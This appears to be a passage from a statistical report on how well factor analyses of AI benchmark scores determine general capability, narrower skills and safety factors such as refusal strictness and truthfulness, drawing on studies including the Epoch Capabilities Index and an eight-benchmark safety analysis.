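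Entering six loadings of 0.50 in the one-factor formula gives the knowledge factor a ρ² of 0.67, but that formula treats the general factor as noise, even though the mathematics tests estimate it well. The matrix formula for several factors accounts for this and gives 0.83, with a γ of 0.66. Any error in estimating the general factor carries over to the knowledge factor, because the two together must explain the knowledge and reading scores. Adding any number of similar knowledge tests therefore couldn't raise ρ² above about 0.87. More mathematics tests would help, and removing the strongest one lowers ρ² to 0.68.

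Narrow factors aren't always less well determined than the general factor, as the first study of this kind shows. In *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023) analyzed 29 language models on 27 tasks from HELM, a suite of language-model tests. They found three factors, which they named comprehension, language modeling and reasoning. Their conventional analysis let the factors correlate and accounted for 82% of the variance, but it reproduced the correlations between tasks badly, with an RMSEA of 0.26. Because 29 models is a small sample, they repeated the analysis with a Bayesian method that assigns each task to at most one factor, and found much the same grouping.

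The Bayesian loadings can be used directly in the one-factor formula, except for those of two reasoning tasks, which are 1.06 and 1.00, and no correlation can exceed 1. The other seven reasoning tasks give reasoning a ρ² of 0.95. Comprehension and language modeling both have a ρ² of 0.97, about the same as the general factor from ten benchmarks.

These figures overstate how well the factors are determined, for different reasons. The comprehension loadings don't reproduce the data. The loadings of HellaSwag, a test of commonsense, and NarrativeQA, a test of understanding books and scripts, imply a correlation of 0.63 between the two, but the observed correlation is 0.97. The language modeling loadings do reproduce the data, but three of the four tasks are the same exercise, predicting the next piece of text, applied to different collections of writing. If an analyst merges them, only two distinct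 tests remain, with a correlation of about 0.80. Two tests with that correlation guarantee a ρ² of only 0.89 and a γ of 0.77. Using similar tests is an easy way to make a factor look determinate, but it also narrows what the factor means.

Maimon, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *From Benchmarks to Skills*, extracted eight factors from 60 AI models' scores on 44 tasks. They chose the number using a common eigenvalue rule and a requirement that the factors explain 85% of the variance. They applied a varimax rotation and asked language models to propose a name for each factor based on the tasks that loaded most strongly on it. Varimax tends to break up a general factor, as the previous section showed, so finding eight uncorrelated skills doesn't count against the existence of a general factor.

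The largest of the eight factors are well supported. Document reading, for example, has eight tasks with loadings of 0.79 to 0.88. But the strongest tasks on the "social and ethical judgment" factor load at only 0.38 and 0.33. Two others, including news summarization, load at about −0.35, so an AI model can score higher on this factor partly by summarizing news worse.

The table gives estimates for the narrower factors. The ranges for the 60-model study are rough because they are based only on the strongest tasks the paper lists and treat each model's positions on the other seven factors as known. The lower end of each range uses a unique variance of 0.38, the highest for any task, and the upper end uses 0.15, the average if the factors explain 85% of the variance.

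| Data | Factor | ρ² | γ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 591 models, 12 tests | Knowledge and reading, apart from general ability | 0.83 | 0.66 |
| 29 models, 27 tasks | Comprehension (poor fit) | 0.97 | 0.95 |
| 29 models, 27 tasks | Reasoning, without the two impossible loadings | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| 29 models, 27 tasks | Language modeling | 0.97 | 0.95 |
| 29 models, 27 tasks | Language modeling, with similar tasks merged | 0.89 or more | 0.77 or more |
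| 60 models, 44 tasks | Faithful summarization and quantitative precision | 0.78 to 0.90 | 0.56 to 0.80 |
| 60 models, 44 tasks | Graduate-level reasoning | 0.74 to 0.88 | 0.48 to 0.76 |
| 60 models, 44 tasks | Social and ethical judgment | 0.56 to 0.77 | 0.13 to 0.53 |

Maimon and colleagues defend their factors partly by citing reliability. They report that the main tasks on each factor are consistent with one another, with coefficients above 0.80. For four tasks to reach that level, their average correlation must be about 0.50. The social and ethical judgment factor accounts for an average correlation of only about 0.12 among its four strongest tasks, so most of their consistency must come from other factors.

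The second is stability. When they removed 30% of the AI models at random, all eight factors reappeared with loadings in nearly the same directions, and removing any one task hardly changed them. This is good evidence against sampling error in the loadings, but the models' positions on the factors can still be poorly determined when the loadings are stable.

Their method for profiling new AI models estimates a model's positions on all eight factors from 12 task scores, then predicts its scores on the full set of tasks. The predictions were mostly accurate in a test on 20 held-out models. But the 12 scores depend on 20 unknowns, eight common factors and 12 unique ones. Different skill profiles can lead to nearly the same predicted scores, so a developer can rely on the predictions more than on the profile.

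### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI's index, the best-known single scale of general capability, uses a different model, which *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* describes as similar to item response theory. AI models count as more capable if they do well on difficult benchmarks, and benchmarks count as more difficult if capable AI models do badly on them, so the fitting procedure has to estimate capability and difficulty together.

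According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, an AI model's expected score on a benchmark follows the two-parameter IRT curve from the opening section. Each benchmark takes the place of a question, and its slope takes the place of the question's discrimination.

Treating each benchmark as one item avoids the mistake of counting thousands of similar questions as separate tests of general capability. The procedure also estimates how far scores on each benchmark typically fall from the curve. This spread includes luck and whatever is specific to the benchmark, so it roughly corresponds to the unique variance in a factor model. It shrinks toward the ends of the scale because scores can't go below 0 or above 1.

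The current version uses Bayesian estimation, whereas an earlier one used conventional estimation. It initially treats every capability within a wide range as equally likely, and it uses no information about an AI model's release date, developer or computing power. An AI model needs at least four scores between 0.1 and 0.9 to be included, because scores near the extremes give little information about its capability. Epoch AI then sets the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet is at 130 and GPT-5 is at 150. Each AI model's published value is the mean of its posterior distribution, with an interval that contains 90% of the probability. The two anchor models have no intervals, so the uncertainty of every other AI model is relative to them.

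This interval treats indeterminacy as posterior uncertainty, as Bartholomew recommended. It includes uncertainty from the limited number of benchmarks as well as sampling error. It doesn't address Maraun's objection that the model may fail to single out one quantity.

The width of the interval depends mainly on the benchmarks' slopes. Epoch AI compares two benchmarks of equal difficulty. On ARC-AGI, an abstract-puzzle test with a slope of 0.21, an AI model needs about 13 more points on the index to raise its expected score from 20% to 80%. On WeirdML, which has a slope of 0.08, it needs about 35 more points.

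If scores in the middle of each benchmark's range typically differ from the curve by 0.1, the central value that Epoch AI assumes before seeing the data, then one ARC-AGI score estimates an AI model's capability with a standard error of about 1.9 points. One WeirdML score does so with a standard error of 5 points. Using four such scores, the minimum for inclusion, halves the standard error if their deviations from the curve are independent.

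Comparing this error with the spread of capabilities gives a rough ρ². If capabilities in a broad set of AI models have a standard deviation of 10 points, four benchmarks like WeirdML give a ρ² of 0.94 and four like ARC-AGI give 0.99. Among close competitors with a standard deviation of 2 points, the same benchmarks give 0.39 and 0.82. These figures are somewhat too high because they treat the difficulties and slopes as known, but ρ² will be higher for AI models with many more than four scores.

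The intervals also assume that, once the index accounts for capability, an AI model's deviations on different benchmarks are unrelated. Ho and colleagues found that these deviations are related for Claude models, as the opening section described. If an AI model has been tested mostly on benchmarks that suit it, its interval will be too narrow and centered too high.

More axes could account for such patterns, but they can also allow more than one solution. *A four-axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* separates fluid intelligence, scientific knowledge and reasoning, agentic capabilities and older question-answering tests. Four of its ten runs settled on a second solution that places groups of people slightly differently. This shifts some forecasts of when AI will overtake those groups by a few months to a few years. An uncertainty interval calculated from only one solution would not include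 the difference between the two.

Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* takes a simpler approach. It keeps the difficulties and slopes from the general index and refits an AI model's capability using only the benchmarks in one field. This wasn't possible for cybersecurity at first because the general index included almost no cybersecurity benchmarks, so Epoch AI went back to the earlier estimation method and added 34 before calculating the scores.

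### How far the result reaches

Indeterminacy in the narrow sense is a small problem for a strong general factor measured by ten or more good benchmarks. Across a wide range of AI models, any two factors that fit such data correlate at about 0.9 or more, so Maraun's many factors would give much the same broad ranking. How far an evaluator can rely on this depends on the AI models and benchmarks in the table, and on whether the factor model that produced the loadings is right.

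With enough positively correlated tests, the formula gives a high ρ² whether or not a single factor explains the correlations. For example, the 27 HELM tasks have an average correlation of 0.56. If we assume that one factor with equal loadings produced those correlations, ρ² is 0.97 and γ is 0.94, almost exactly the values for the ten-benchmark study. Yet Burnell and colleagues concluded that the same tasks need three factors.

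A high value for a mixed group of AI models also doesn't guarantee a high value among frontier models, as the previous section explained. Under the assumptions used there, if the factor's standard deviation among frontier models is half that of the 156 models, s falls from 36.8 to 9.2, which still gives a ρ² of 0.90 and a γ of 0.80. If the standard deviation is only a fifth as large, ρ² is 0.60 and γ is 0.19. Two valid factors could then rank the leading AI models in substantially different orders, although both would put all of them far above the older ones.

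The general factor also may not cover abilities that the benchmarks leave out. Haznitrama and colleagues gave ten AI models visual puzzles of the kind used in human intelligence tests, in which the test-taker completes a pattern of shapes. Scores on these puzzles correlated at only 0.09 with the average of 11 standard benchmarks, the ten in the factor analysis and one other. With so few AI models, the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.7. But the general factor's high ρ² is no reason to expect a strong correlation, because ρ² measures only how well the ten benchmarks determine what they have in common. Epoch AI's general index includes almost no cybersecurity tests, so it may likewise fail to cover cybersecurity ability, which matters much more to safety than solving visual puzzles does.

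Finally, the calculations don't show what causes the loadings. The same loadings, and therefore the same ρ², could come from a shared ability, differences in computing power or developers training on similar tasks. Epoch AI's own component analysis, which found a second component alongside the general one, is relevant to the question of causes.

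## What could produce a general capability factor

The calculations in the previous section can't show what produces the general factor. The cause matters most for skills that the benchmarks leave out. If a single ability lies behind the scores, a rising general factor suggests that untested skills are improving too. If developers have to train each skill separately, an untested skill may not have improved at all.

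### One ability or many investments

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* reports a principal component analysis of the scores behind the Epoch Capabilities Index. The analysis covers benchmarks created since 2023 and models with at least eight scores, and it estimates a model's missing scores from the five most similar models. The first component accounts for about half the variance. Its weights are all positive and fairly even. Among the twelve benchmarks that carry 80% of the total weight, they range from 0.30 for GPQA Diamond to 0.19 for the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark.

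Parallel analysis barely distinguishes the second component from noise. This component gives positive weights to simulated office work, computer use and the factory-building game Factorio, and negative weights to video understanding, visual physics and the hardest mathematics. Epoch AI calls it "Claudiness" because the five AI models that score highest on it are all versions of Anthropic's Claude, while the five lowest are all from OpenAI. Filling in missing scores from an AI model's nearest neighbors may exaggerate this pattern, since those neighbors are often from the same developer.

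The essay describes two worlds that could produce the large first component. In the "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so a developer who raises it improves performance on all of them. In the "contingent" world, each ability takes separate work, but developers work on all of them because customers want them all. AlphaGo, which was superhuman at Go and could do nothing else, fits the contingent world. Early language models fit the deep one, because training them to predict ordinary web text let them beat specialized systems at many language tasks.

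Benchmark scores look much the same whether a single ability or the developer's total resources produce the correlations, because the equations are the same. Suppose ten skills share no underlying ability, but 80% of the variance in each comes from the developer's total resources and the rest from how much attention that skill happened to get. Any two skills then correlate at 0.8. A one-factor model fits perfectly with loadings of 0.89, and by this report's calculation ρ² is 0.976, almost the same as the 0.974 for the ten benchmarks in the previous section. The factor in this example is the developer's total resources. If a single ability accounted for the same 80%, no measure of fit or determinacy would change.

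Epoch AI regards Claudiness as slight evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic concentrated on coding agents and its models didn't become exceptional at advanced mathematics as a side effect. It gives more weight to developers' heavy spending on specialized training data, though it adds that such training might still generalize well. Later results in Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) support the basic pattern, with most generations of Claude doing better at software engineering than their general scores implied. The gap in mathematics may be closing, since the mathematics scores of Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 are within one point of their general scores. Extra investment in mathematics could explain that, but the scores alone aren't enough to establish the cause.

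A larger dataset also has a second component with Claude models near the top. In *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026) collected 2,604 scores for 84 AI models on 133 benchmarks. When they hid some scores and predicted them from the rest, two components gave the best predictions. The first component orders AI models by overall strength. Four of the five models at the top of the second are versions of Claude, and the other is Meta's Llama 4 Maverick. The second component has coding and long documents at the Claude end, and competition mathematics and web-search agents at the other. Epoch AI's component also has mathematics at the opposite end from Claude, but it puts agent tasks at the Claude end, so the two analyses may not have found the same dimension.

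Either way, a second component is only indirect evidence about the first. It shows that one ability plus noise can't fully explain the scores. But in a deep world, a powerful shared ability could produce the first component while some specialization from differences in training produces the second.

### Correlations without a common cause

The contingent world still has a common cause, the developer's resources, but intelligence researchers have described cases that have none. In 1916 the psychologist Godfrey Thomson showed that the correlations Spearman found between mental tests could arise if each test draws on a sample of many independent elements. Two tests then correlate because their samples overlap. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) places Thomson's explanation among several theories that accept *g* as a statistical regularity but deny that any single capacity produces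 it.

To illustrate the argument with a small example made for this report, suppose AI models differ in seven independent elements, A to G, such as knowing a programming library, doing arithmetic or keeping to a required format. Each element has a variance of 1, and the score on each of seven tests is the sum of four elements.

| Test | Elements it adds up |
|---|---|
| 1 | D, E, F, G |
| 2 | B, C, F, G |
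| 3 | B, C, D, E |
| 4 | A, C, E, G |
| 5 | A, C, D, F |
| 6 | A, B, E, F |
| 7 | A, B, D, G |

Every pair of tests shares exactly two elements. Each test has a variance of 4 and each pair a covariance of 2, so all 21 correlations are 0.5. A one-factor model fits them perfectly, with loadings of 0.71, a ρ² of 0.875 and a γ of 0.75. The first principal component accounts for 57% of the variance, close to Epoch AI's figure of half. But no element is in more than four of the seven tests, so no single element causes all the scores.

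The case also makes it harder to treat indeterminacy as ordinary uncertainty. Someone who knows the table can calculate every element exactly. Element A, for example, is half the sum of Tests 4 to 7, minus a quarter of the sum of all seven tests. Nothing about these AI models is hidden, but the factor model still leaves an eighth of the factor's variance undetermined. An interval around the factor score would express uncertainty about a quantity that doesn't exist in this example.

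Tests can also draw their elements at random. If there are very many elements, the correlation between two tests is then the square root of one test's share of the elements times the square root of the other's. This is Spearman's product rule, with the square roots as loadings. Tests that draw on 64%, 49%, 49%, 36% and 25% of the elements would reproduce the five-test example used throughout this report.

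As more tests draw on the same pool of elements, the factor score converges on the pool's total. This total can be highly determinate and useful without causing anything. Krakauer cites one of the best-known findings in favor of *g*, that general factors from independently built sets of human tests correlate above 0.95. Sampling also predicts this finding, because two large sets of tests would agree closely on the total whether or not a single capacity produced it.

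Mutualism, which Han van der Maas and colleagues proposed in 2006, starts from abilities that are independent at first but strengthen one another as they develop. An AI model that reads code well might learn more from the mathematics in its training data, and the reverse. Suppose there are seven abilities, each with its own independent starting level, Kᵢ, and each gaining a tenth of a point for every point of every other ability. Once development settles down,

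xᵢ = Kᵢ + 0.1 × (the sum of the other six abilities)

Solving the seven equations gives a correlation of 0.48 between any two abilities. Because all the correlations are equal, a one-factor model again fits perfectly, with loadings of 0.70, a ρ² of 0.87 and a γ of 0.74. The abilities again have no common cause, since their starting levels are unrelated and they correlate only because they affect one another.

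Nobody has shown that language models work in either of these ways. But positive correlations and a good one-factor fit don't rule out either one, so anyone who infers a single ability from them needs another reason to reject both.

### Model size

If children aged five to fifteen took almost any set of school tests, their scores would show a strong general factor, because older children do better on all of them. Someone who didn't know their ages could mistake the effect of age for a difference in talent. A language model's size, usually measured by its number of parameters, could have the same effect. Larger models tend to do better on most benchmarks, and a factor model that leaves out size will attribute the shared improvement to a latent variable.

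*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, by Ryan Kearns, proposes a "structured capabilities model" to separate the two. It keeps the factor model's equation for the scores and adds another for the factors:

x = Λξ + ε, where ξ = w log n + ζ

Here n is the AI model's size in parameters, w holds the effect of size on each capability, and ζ is the part of each capability that size doesn't explain. Size therefore affects scores only through capabilities.

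Kearns fitted five factors to the scores of 4,395 AI models from the Open LLM Leaderboard on 19 tasks from the reasoning benchmark BBH. Some versions of the analysis used the scores as reported, while others transformed them to allow for lucky guesses and for the S-shaped curve along which scores rise with model size. The table compares three versions. RMSEA measures misfit, so lower is better.

| Scores | Size included | Two largest factors' shares of common variance | RMSEA |
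|---|---|---|---|
| As reported | No | 72% and 16% | 0.088 |
| Transformed | No | 41% and 37% | 0.062 |
| Transformed | Yes | 41% and 36% | 0.068 |

Kearns compares the first row with the third and concludes that the dominant factor was an illusion caused by size. The second row undermines this conclusion, because the transformation had already removed the dominant factor before size entered the model. The factor may also have survived in another form, since the five factors can correlate with one another, and correlated factors can hide a general one, as the earlier rotation example showed. The three largest factors in the full version all rise with size, which by itself would make them correlate at roughly 0.4 to 0.5.

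Adding size makes the fit slightly worse by RMSEA, with or without the transformation, but it improves two criteria that weigh likelihood against the number of parameters. On the transformed scores, the Akaike criterion falls from 222,038 to 218,743 (lower is better). This is good evidence that size helps to predict the scores, but it doesn't show that AI models share nothing else.

A simpler analysis in the same work better shows how much size explains. Kearns predicted each task score from parameter count alone and analyzed the residuals. The average rank correlation between tasks fell from 0.64 to 0.48, and the largest eigenvalue fell from 11.70 to 9.34, or from 62% to 49% of the variance in 19 tasks. Parameter count therefore accounts for about a fifth of the largest component. The rest could still reflect scale in a broader sense, because two AI models with the same number of parameters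 may have had very different amounts of training.

Kearns also tested whether the capability estimates predict scores on new tasks, leaving out each of the 19 tasks in turn and estimating capabilities from the other 18. Kearns then fitted a regression to the lowest 80% of scores on the missing task and used it to predict the highest 20%. The mean squared error averaged 1.16 for the structured model, 1.47 for principal components and 3.56 for size alone.

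The structured model did better than principal components on 12 of the 19 tasks, but the difference isn't statistically significant (p = 0.64). A paired test, which accounts for both methods predicting the same tasks, gives p of about 0.18 by this report's calculation. Most of the gap comes from a single task, which lists a person's activities during a day and asks when they could have done something else. Without it, the averages are 0.89 and 0.99. The poor result for size alone is more telling, because whatever the tasks have in common predicts a new task much better than parameter count does. That would be odd if the general factor were only a stand-in for parameter count.

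Even a general factor that tracked size perfectly could be an ability. Size might raise a single ability that raises every score, or it might raise many abilities separately. Kearns acknowledges that the data are observational and can't show what causes what.

### Correlations over time

Release date can inflate correlations in the same way as model size. Epoch AI finds a median rank correlation of 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 between benchmarks in different ones, but warns that a wide range of release dates raises these correlations. For example, one measure of the length of tasks that AI agents can complete covers models from GPT-2 XL in 2019 to Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025. Models released that far apart will rank in the same order on almost any test.

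Krakauer tried to remove this effect from the scores of 19 AI models on five benchmarks: MMLU (general knowledge), GSM8K (school arithmetic), MATH (competition mathematics), HumanEval (short programs) and GPQA Diamond. Release date explains between 47% and 72% of the variance in each benchmark. After Krakauer subtracted the time trend, all ten correlations between pairs of benchmarks were still positive, and the first component's share of the variance fell from 90% to 77%. The tendency of later AI models to be better at everything therefore explains only part of the correlation between benchmarks.

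Krakauer then removed the first component and examined the correlations that remained. Seven of the ten were negative, with an average of −0.24. Krakauer interprets these as trade-offs hidden by general capability, such as one between knowledge and code.

But removing the first component produces an average correlation close to that whatever the AI models are like. The first component weights the five benchmarks almost equally, so removing it is much like subtracting each AI model's average score. The five remainders for each AI model must then add up to about zero, so if one is high, the others must on average be low. If the remainders have equal variances and add up to exactly zero, their average correlation is exactly −1/4. Benchmarks that measured a single ability plus independent noise would give the same result.

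The differences among the ten correlations are more informative than their average. After the removal, MATH and GPQA Diamond correlate at +0.59, GSM8K and HumanEval at +0.53, and GSM8K and GPQA Diamond at −0.80. Krakauer infers that there are two groups of tests, one that requires hard reasoning and one that requires careful execution. Parallel analysis could not have confirmed a second component, because the five eigenvalues must add up to 5 and the first is 4.50. That leaves 0.50 for the other four together, while the threshold for the second alone was 1.48. The second component accounts for about two thirds of the variance left by the first, which is some evidence for a real second dimension.

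Krakauer's main claim is that the general factor rose and then fell. The first component accounts for 92% of the variance in the five benchmarks among seven AI models released between March 2023 and March 2024, and 77% among seven released from April to September 2024. The partial correlation between MATH and GPQA Diamond fell from +0.92 to +0.13 over the same period, while the one between GSM8K and GPQA Diamond stayed near −0.75. Krakauer attributes the decline to specialization, as developers moved from simply building larger AI models to using different architectures, specialized training and tools.

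If more data confirmed this trend, it would favor the contingent world, where correlations last only as long as developers improve everything together. But the evidence is weak. The two percentages correspond to average correlations of about 0.89 and 0.72, and a correlation of 0.7 estimated from seven AI models has a standard error of about 0.2. Average scores also rose from 59% to 80% between the two periods, so saturation could have lowered the correlations without any change in how abilities relate.

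### Experiments that could separate the explanations

Experiments could settle the question where correlations can't, because the explanations predict different results when someone changes one thing. The table shows these predictions for seven equally good tests with correlations of about 0.5, including the two cases worked out above. The figures assume that training improves the underlying skill and, in the sampling case, raises all four elements of the trained test equally.

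| Explanation | Gain on each other test when training raises one by 10 points | Scores on an unusual test that nobody prepared for |
|---|---|---|
| One ability | 10 points | Correlate with the general factor |
| Separate investments | 0 | Correlate little with it |
| Sampling | 5 points | Correlate if the test uses the same elements |
| Mutualism | 2 points | Correlate if other abilities strengthen the one tested |

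Size isn't listed because it could work through any of these mechanisms.

**Training on one skill.** Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2025) report the closest existing experiment in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*. They gave 61 open models the same extra training for each of 24 benchmarks before testing them on it. They did this to remove differences in how much developers had already trained their models on the kind of task in the test. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) had argued that one family of AI models may look better than another only because of such differences.

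Equal preparation made the benchmarks agree much more. The average rank correlation (Kendall's τ) between benchmarks rose from 0.52 to 0.76, and agreement increased for 274 of the 276 pairs. The first component's share of the variance rose from 70% to 86%, and among Qwen models alone it reached 93%. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the smaller components in ordinary benchmark data may reflect uneven exposure to particular tasks, which would also fit Claudiness. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) reports a similar increase in agreement between two mathematics benchmarks, using a method that needs no separate training set.

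The result counts against the simplest contingent account, in which the correlations come only from how thoroughly developers prepared each AI model for every task. If that were so, equal preparation should have weakened the correlations. Something else must make an AI model learn many tasks well. It needn't be a single ability, because the first component also rises with the computing power used in the original training. The AI models range from GPT-2 to Qwen 2.5, and a few rounds of extra training can't cancel such a large difference in their original training.

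Zhang and colleagues also tested each trained model only on the benchmark it had trained for, so the experiment doesn't measure transfer. They already have 1,464 trained models, one for each pairing of an AI model with a benchmark. Testing each on the other 23 benchmarks would show how far a gain in one skill spreads to others.

Gains that spread from the trained benchmark to others would be stronger evidence than gains that didn't spread, because training can teach the quirks of a test without improving the skill behind it. A gain could therefore be confined to one benchmark even if a single ability underlies all the scores. The pattern of gains would matter as well as their size. If there is a single ability, other tests should gain more the higher their loadings on the general factor, whereas the sampling account predicts larger gains on tests that share more content with the trained one.

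Epoch AI proposes looking for a benchmark that measures something unusual and hasn't leaked into training data, then checking whether it correlates with the general component. Epoch notes that outsiders can't be sure what counts as unusual, because they don't know what developers trained on. It also notes that benchmarks on which the best AI models do badly attract more attention, which could make weak correlations look more common than they are.

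Haznitrama and colleagues designed their tests partly for this purpose, targeting basic cognitive tasks that ordinary benchmarks miss. The near-zero correlation they found for visual puzzles is consistent with separate investments, but it comes from only ten AI models. With 50 models, a true correlation of zero would typically give a 95% interval of about −0.28 to 0.28, which would exclude the loadings above 0.75 that ordinary benchmarks have. The models should also be of similar age and size. Otherwise, even an unusual test could correlate with the general factor just because newer and larger models do better on it.

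The third experiment would train many AI models on different mixtures of data, with the same architecture, parameter count and computing power. If size alone produces the general factor, the correlations should disappear.

A fixed budget also means that improving one skill leaves less for the others. Suppose, in the seven-test examples, that every AI model has the same total to divide among its skills (under separate investments), elements (under sampling) or starting levels (under mutualism), and only the division varies. By this report's calculation, the correlations then fall from about 0.5 to −0.17 in all three cases. If the tests instead reflect a single ability, models could still differ in it if some mixtures of data build it better than others, and the correlations would stay positive.

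Positive correlations would still need checking, because some training mixtures may be of higher quality and improve many separate skills at once. Researchers could test for this by training some of the AI models further on a single skill and seeing whether their other skills improve.

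## How well safety and propensity factors are determined

Safety factors are usually measured with much less evidence than general capability. In the clearest study of general capability, ten benchmarks load on one factor, whereas a factor such as truthfulness may have only two. AI models' positions on such a factor are then uncertain, apart from any uncertainty about what causes it. All values of ρ² and γ in this section are this report's own calculations.

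### Eight benchmarks, two or three factors

In August 2026, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues published a factor analysis of eight safety benchmarks, using answers from 192 AI models to 5,255 prompts. Five of the benchmarks (HarmBench, SORRY-Bench, AdvBench, Do-Not-Answer and AHB) consist of harmful requests and score refusals higher. OR-Bench-Hard contains requests that only look harmful, and scores answering them higher. TruthfulQA contains questions that invite common falsehoods, and Health-ORSC tests harm that depends on context.

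The researchers fitted a two-parameter IRT model to each benchmark, which gave every AI model eight estimated abilities. They then ran a factor analysis with correlated factors on the 134 AI models with complete scores. The IRT step was fragile because there were many more prompts than AI models. When they split the AI models in half and fitted each half separately, the 25 AdvBench prompts with the highest discrimination in one half kept only 28% of that discrimination in the other. Adding priors, which pull extreme estimates toward typical values, raised this to 68%.

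A single factor explains 47% of the variance in the abilities and fits badly, with an RMSEA of 0.32. Two factors explain 69% and three explain 77%. The researchers chose three, but their criteria give different answers. The comparative fit index, which should be at least 0.95, is 0.88 with two factors and 0.97 with three. One version of parallel analysis gives three factors and another gives two, while RMSEA doesn't reach a good value with any number of factors. The researchers also fitted all the prompts at once, without estimating benchmark abilities first. In that analysis, the Bayesian information criterion, which penalizes extra parameters, was best with two dimensions. Predictions for held-out AI models improved with each added dimension up to four, the most they tried, though only slightly after the third. They regard at least two dimensions as well supported and say their data don't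 clearly show whether there are two or three.

The researchers named the three factors refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm. HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and AHB are at one end of refusal strictness, and OR-Bench-Hard is at the other. TruthfulQA and Do-Not-Answer define truthfulness, and AdvBench and Health-ORSC define contextual harm. They caution that these names summarize patterns of loadings and aren't necessarily validated constructs.

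### Determinacy of the three factors

The paper gives correlations between benchmarks but no table of loadings, so the calculations below assume that all benchmarks on a factor have equal loadings and ignore links between factors. The refusal figures use the three benchmarks whose average correlation the paper reports, after reversing OR-Bench-Hard. The last column assumes normally distributed factors.

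| Factor | Benchmarks | Average correlation | ρ² | γ | Pairs of AI models that the two most different valid factors order differently |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal strictness | HarmBench, SORRY-Bench, OR-Bench-Hard | 0.78 | 0.91 | 0.83 | 19% |
| Contextual harm | AdvBench, Health-ORSC | 0.58 | 0.73 | 0.47 | 34% |
| Truthfulness | TruthfulQA, Do-Not-Answer | 0.52 | 0.68 | 0.37 | 38% |

Two unrelated rankings would disagree on 50% of pairs, so 38% is a lot of disagreement between factors that fit the same data equally well. On the posterior view, an AI model needs a truthfulness score 1.31 standard deviations above another's to have a 95% chance of being higher on the factor. The required gap is 0.68 for refusal strictness and 0.38 for the ten-benchmark capability factor. Raising γ for truthfulness to 0.8 would require nine benchmarks as strongly related to the factor as these two.

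The values for the two pairs are minimums, as the two-test formula showed. Sampling error adds uncertainty. If the 134 AI models were independent, the 95% interval for γ would run from about 0.25 to 0.62 for contextual harm and from 0.11 to 0.55 for truthfulness.

Correlations between factors also affect how well each factor is determined. Contextual harm correlates at 0.65 with refusal strictness, so the matrix formula for several factors raises contextual harm's ρ² from 0.73 to 0.77 and its γ from 0.47 to 0.54. Refusal strictness gains almost nothing, and its γ stays at 0.83. Truthfulness gains nothing from the refusal benchmarks because its correlation with refusal strictness is only 0.01.

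As in the earlier example of reasoning and coding, this gain does little to distinguish the two factors. For the part of contextual harm that refusal strictness doesn't predict, ρ² is only 0.59 and γ is 0.18. An evaluator would need to measure that part to claim that an AI model handles contextual harm unusually well for its refusal strictness.

The refusal figure looks strong, but it assumes equal loadings, which don't describe those benchmarks well. HarmBench and SORRY-Bench correlate at 0.89 with each other and at −0.77 and −0.67 with OR-Bench-Hard, though the paper doesn't specify which of these two correlations belongs to which benchmark. Solving for the loadings, as in the opening section, gives one of the two harm benchmarks a squared loading of 1.02, above the maximum possible value of 1. Sampling error could easily produce this result, as could content that HarmBench and SORRY-Bench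 share beyond refusal strictness, since both consist of harmful requests.

Merging HarmBench and SORRY-Bench into one score is the cautious choice. The merged score correlates at 0.74 with the reversed OR-Bench-Hard, which guarantees a ρ² of only 0.85 and a γ of 0.70. However, the one-dimensional fit to individual prompts supports the higher γ of 0.83. Its average loadings were 0.92 for HarmBench, 0.90 for SORRY-Bench and −0.64 for OR-Bench-Hard. Treating these as benchmark loadings gives the same γ, although averages over prompts are only a rough substitute for them. Including AHB with a loading of 0.7 would raise γ only to 0.84.

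The truthfulness figure is less certain because TruthfulQA and AHB correlate at −0.56. If each loaded only on its own factor, their correlation would be close to zero, so at least one must also load on another factor. If TruthfulQA had a loading of −0.6 on refusal strictness, an analyst could use the refusal benchmarks to remove part of its apparent noise, and the ρ² of truthfulness could rise to as much as 0.84. Fitted loadings would show whether TruthfulQA does load on refusal strictness. A researcher's activity page on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models and data, lists a contribution of responses and judge scores for seven of the eight benchmarks, so others can calculate most of the correlations.

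### Problems with the factor names

Even a determinate factor may not measure what its name suggests. AdvBench and Health-ORSC define the contextual harm factor, yet AdvBench consists of harmful requests much like those in the refusal benchmarks. These two are also the only benchmarks of the eight that the researchers scored by string matching, which looks for set phrases in the answer. An AI model that refuses in stock phrases could score higher on both than one that declines in its own words. The correlation of 0.58 might therefore partly reflect how AI models word their refusals. Scoring both benchmarks with a language model as judge, as the researchers did for HarmBench, would test this explanation.

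Truthfulness has a similar problem, because half the evidence for this factor comes from Do-Not-Answer, which tests whether models refuse harmful requests, not whether they tell the truth. The two benchmarks may still measure a real shared tendency, such as caution about unsupported statements, but a correlation of 0.52 can't show what that tendency is.

Refusal strictness has better support, but a stricter AI model isn't necessarily safer. It refuses more requests, both harmful and harmless. If an evaluator averages scores on HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and OR-Bench-Hard, the last partly cancels the other two. Under the equal-loadings assumption, that average shares 54% of its variance with the factor, compared with 91% after reversing OR-Bench-Hard. The reversed average measures strictness more accurately, but models score higher on it for refusing harmless requests. Factor analysis can't determine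 how much a wrongly refused harmless request should count against a correctly refused harmful one, so an evaluator who wants a safety score has to choose that weighting.

Ai2 found a related mixture in WildJailbreak, which contains both harmful and harmless prompts. In its analysis, the harmful prompts were more closely associated with safety, and the harmless ones more closely with general reasoning. Answering a harmless request that looks dangerous may therefore depend on ability as well as willingness.

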